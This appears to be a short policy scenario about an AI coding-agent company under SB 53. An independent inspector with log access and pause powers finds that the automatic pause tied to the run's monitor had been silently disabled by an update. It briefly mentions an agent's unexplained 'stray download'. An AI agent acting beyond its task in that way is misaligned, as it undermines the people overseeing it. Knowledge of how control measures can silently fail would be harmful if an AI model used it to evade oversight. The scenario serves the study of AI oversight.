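The coding-agent company has $600 million in annual revenue, and its base model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so SB 53 applies to it in full. Its lawyers conclude that it didn't have to report the stray download, because the agent didn't hurt or deceive anyone. The chief executive decides to bring in an inspector for the next run anyway.

The company pays a year's fee in advance to the university group that handles its near-miss reports, and the group chooses the inspector. She gets a badge and can read the logs, the safety case and the review panel's decisions. Employees may talk to her without telling their managers. She can pause a run, but only the panel can restart it. She can publish her findings after 30 days, and the company may remove only trade secrets, personal data and unfixed flaws.

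On her third night, the inspector arrives unannounced and asks the engineer on duty to disconnect the monitor. According to the safety case, the run will then pause by itself within ten minutes. After 50 minutes it is still going, so she pauses it herself. The infrastructure engineer finds that an update two weeks earlier had switched off the automatic pause. The team had tested the pause in 20 drills, all before the update.
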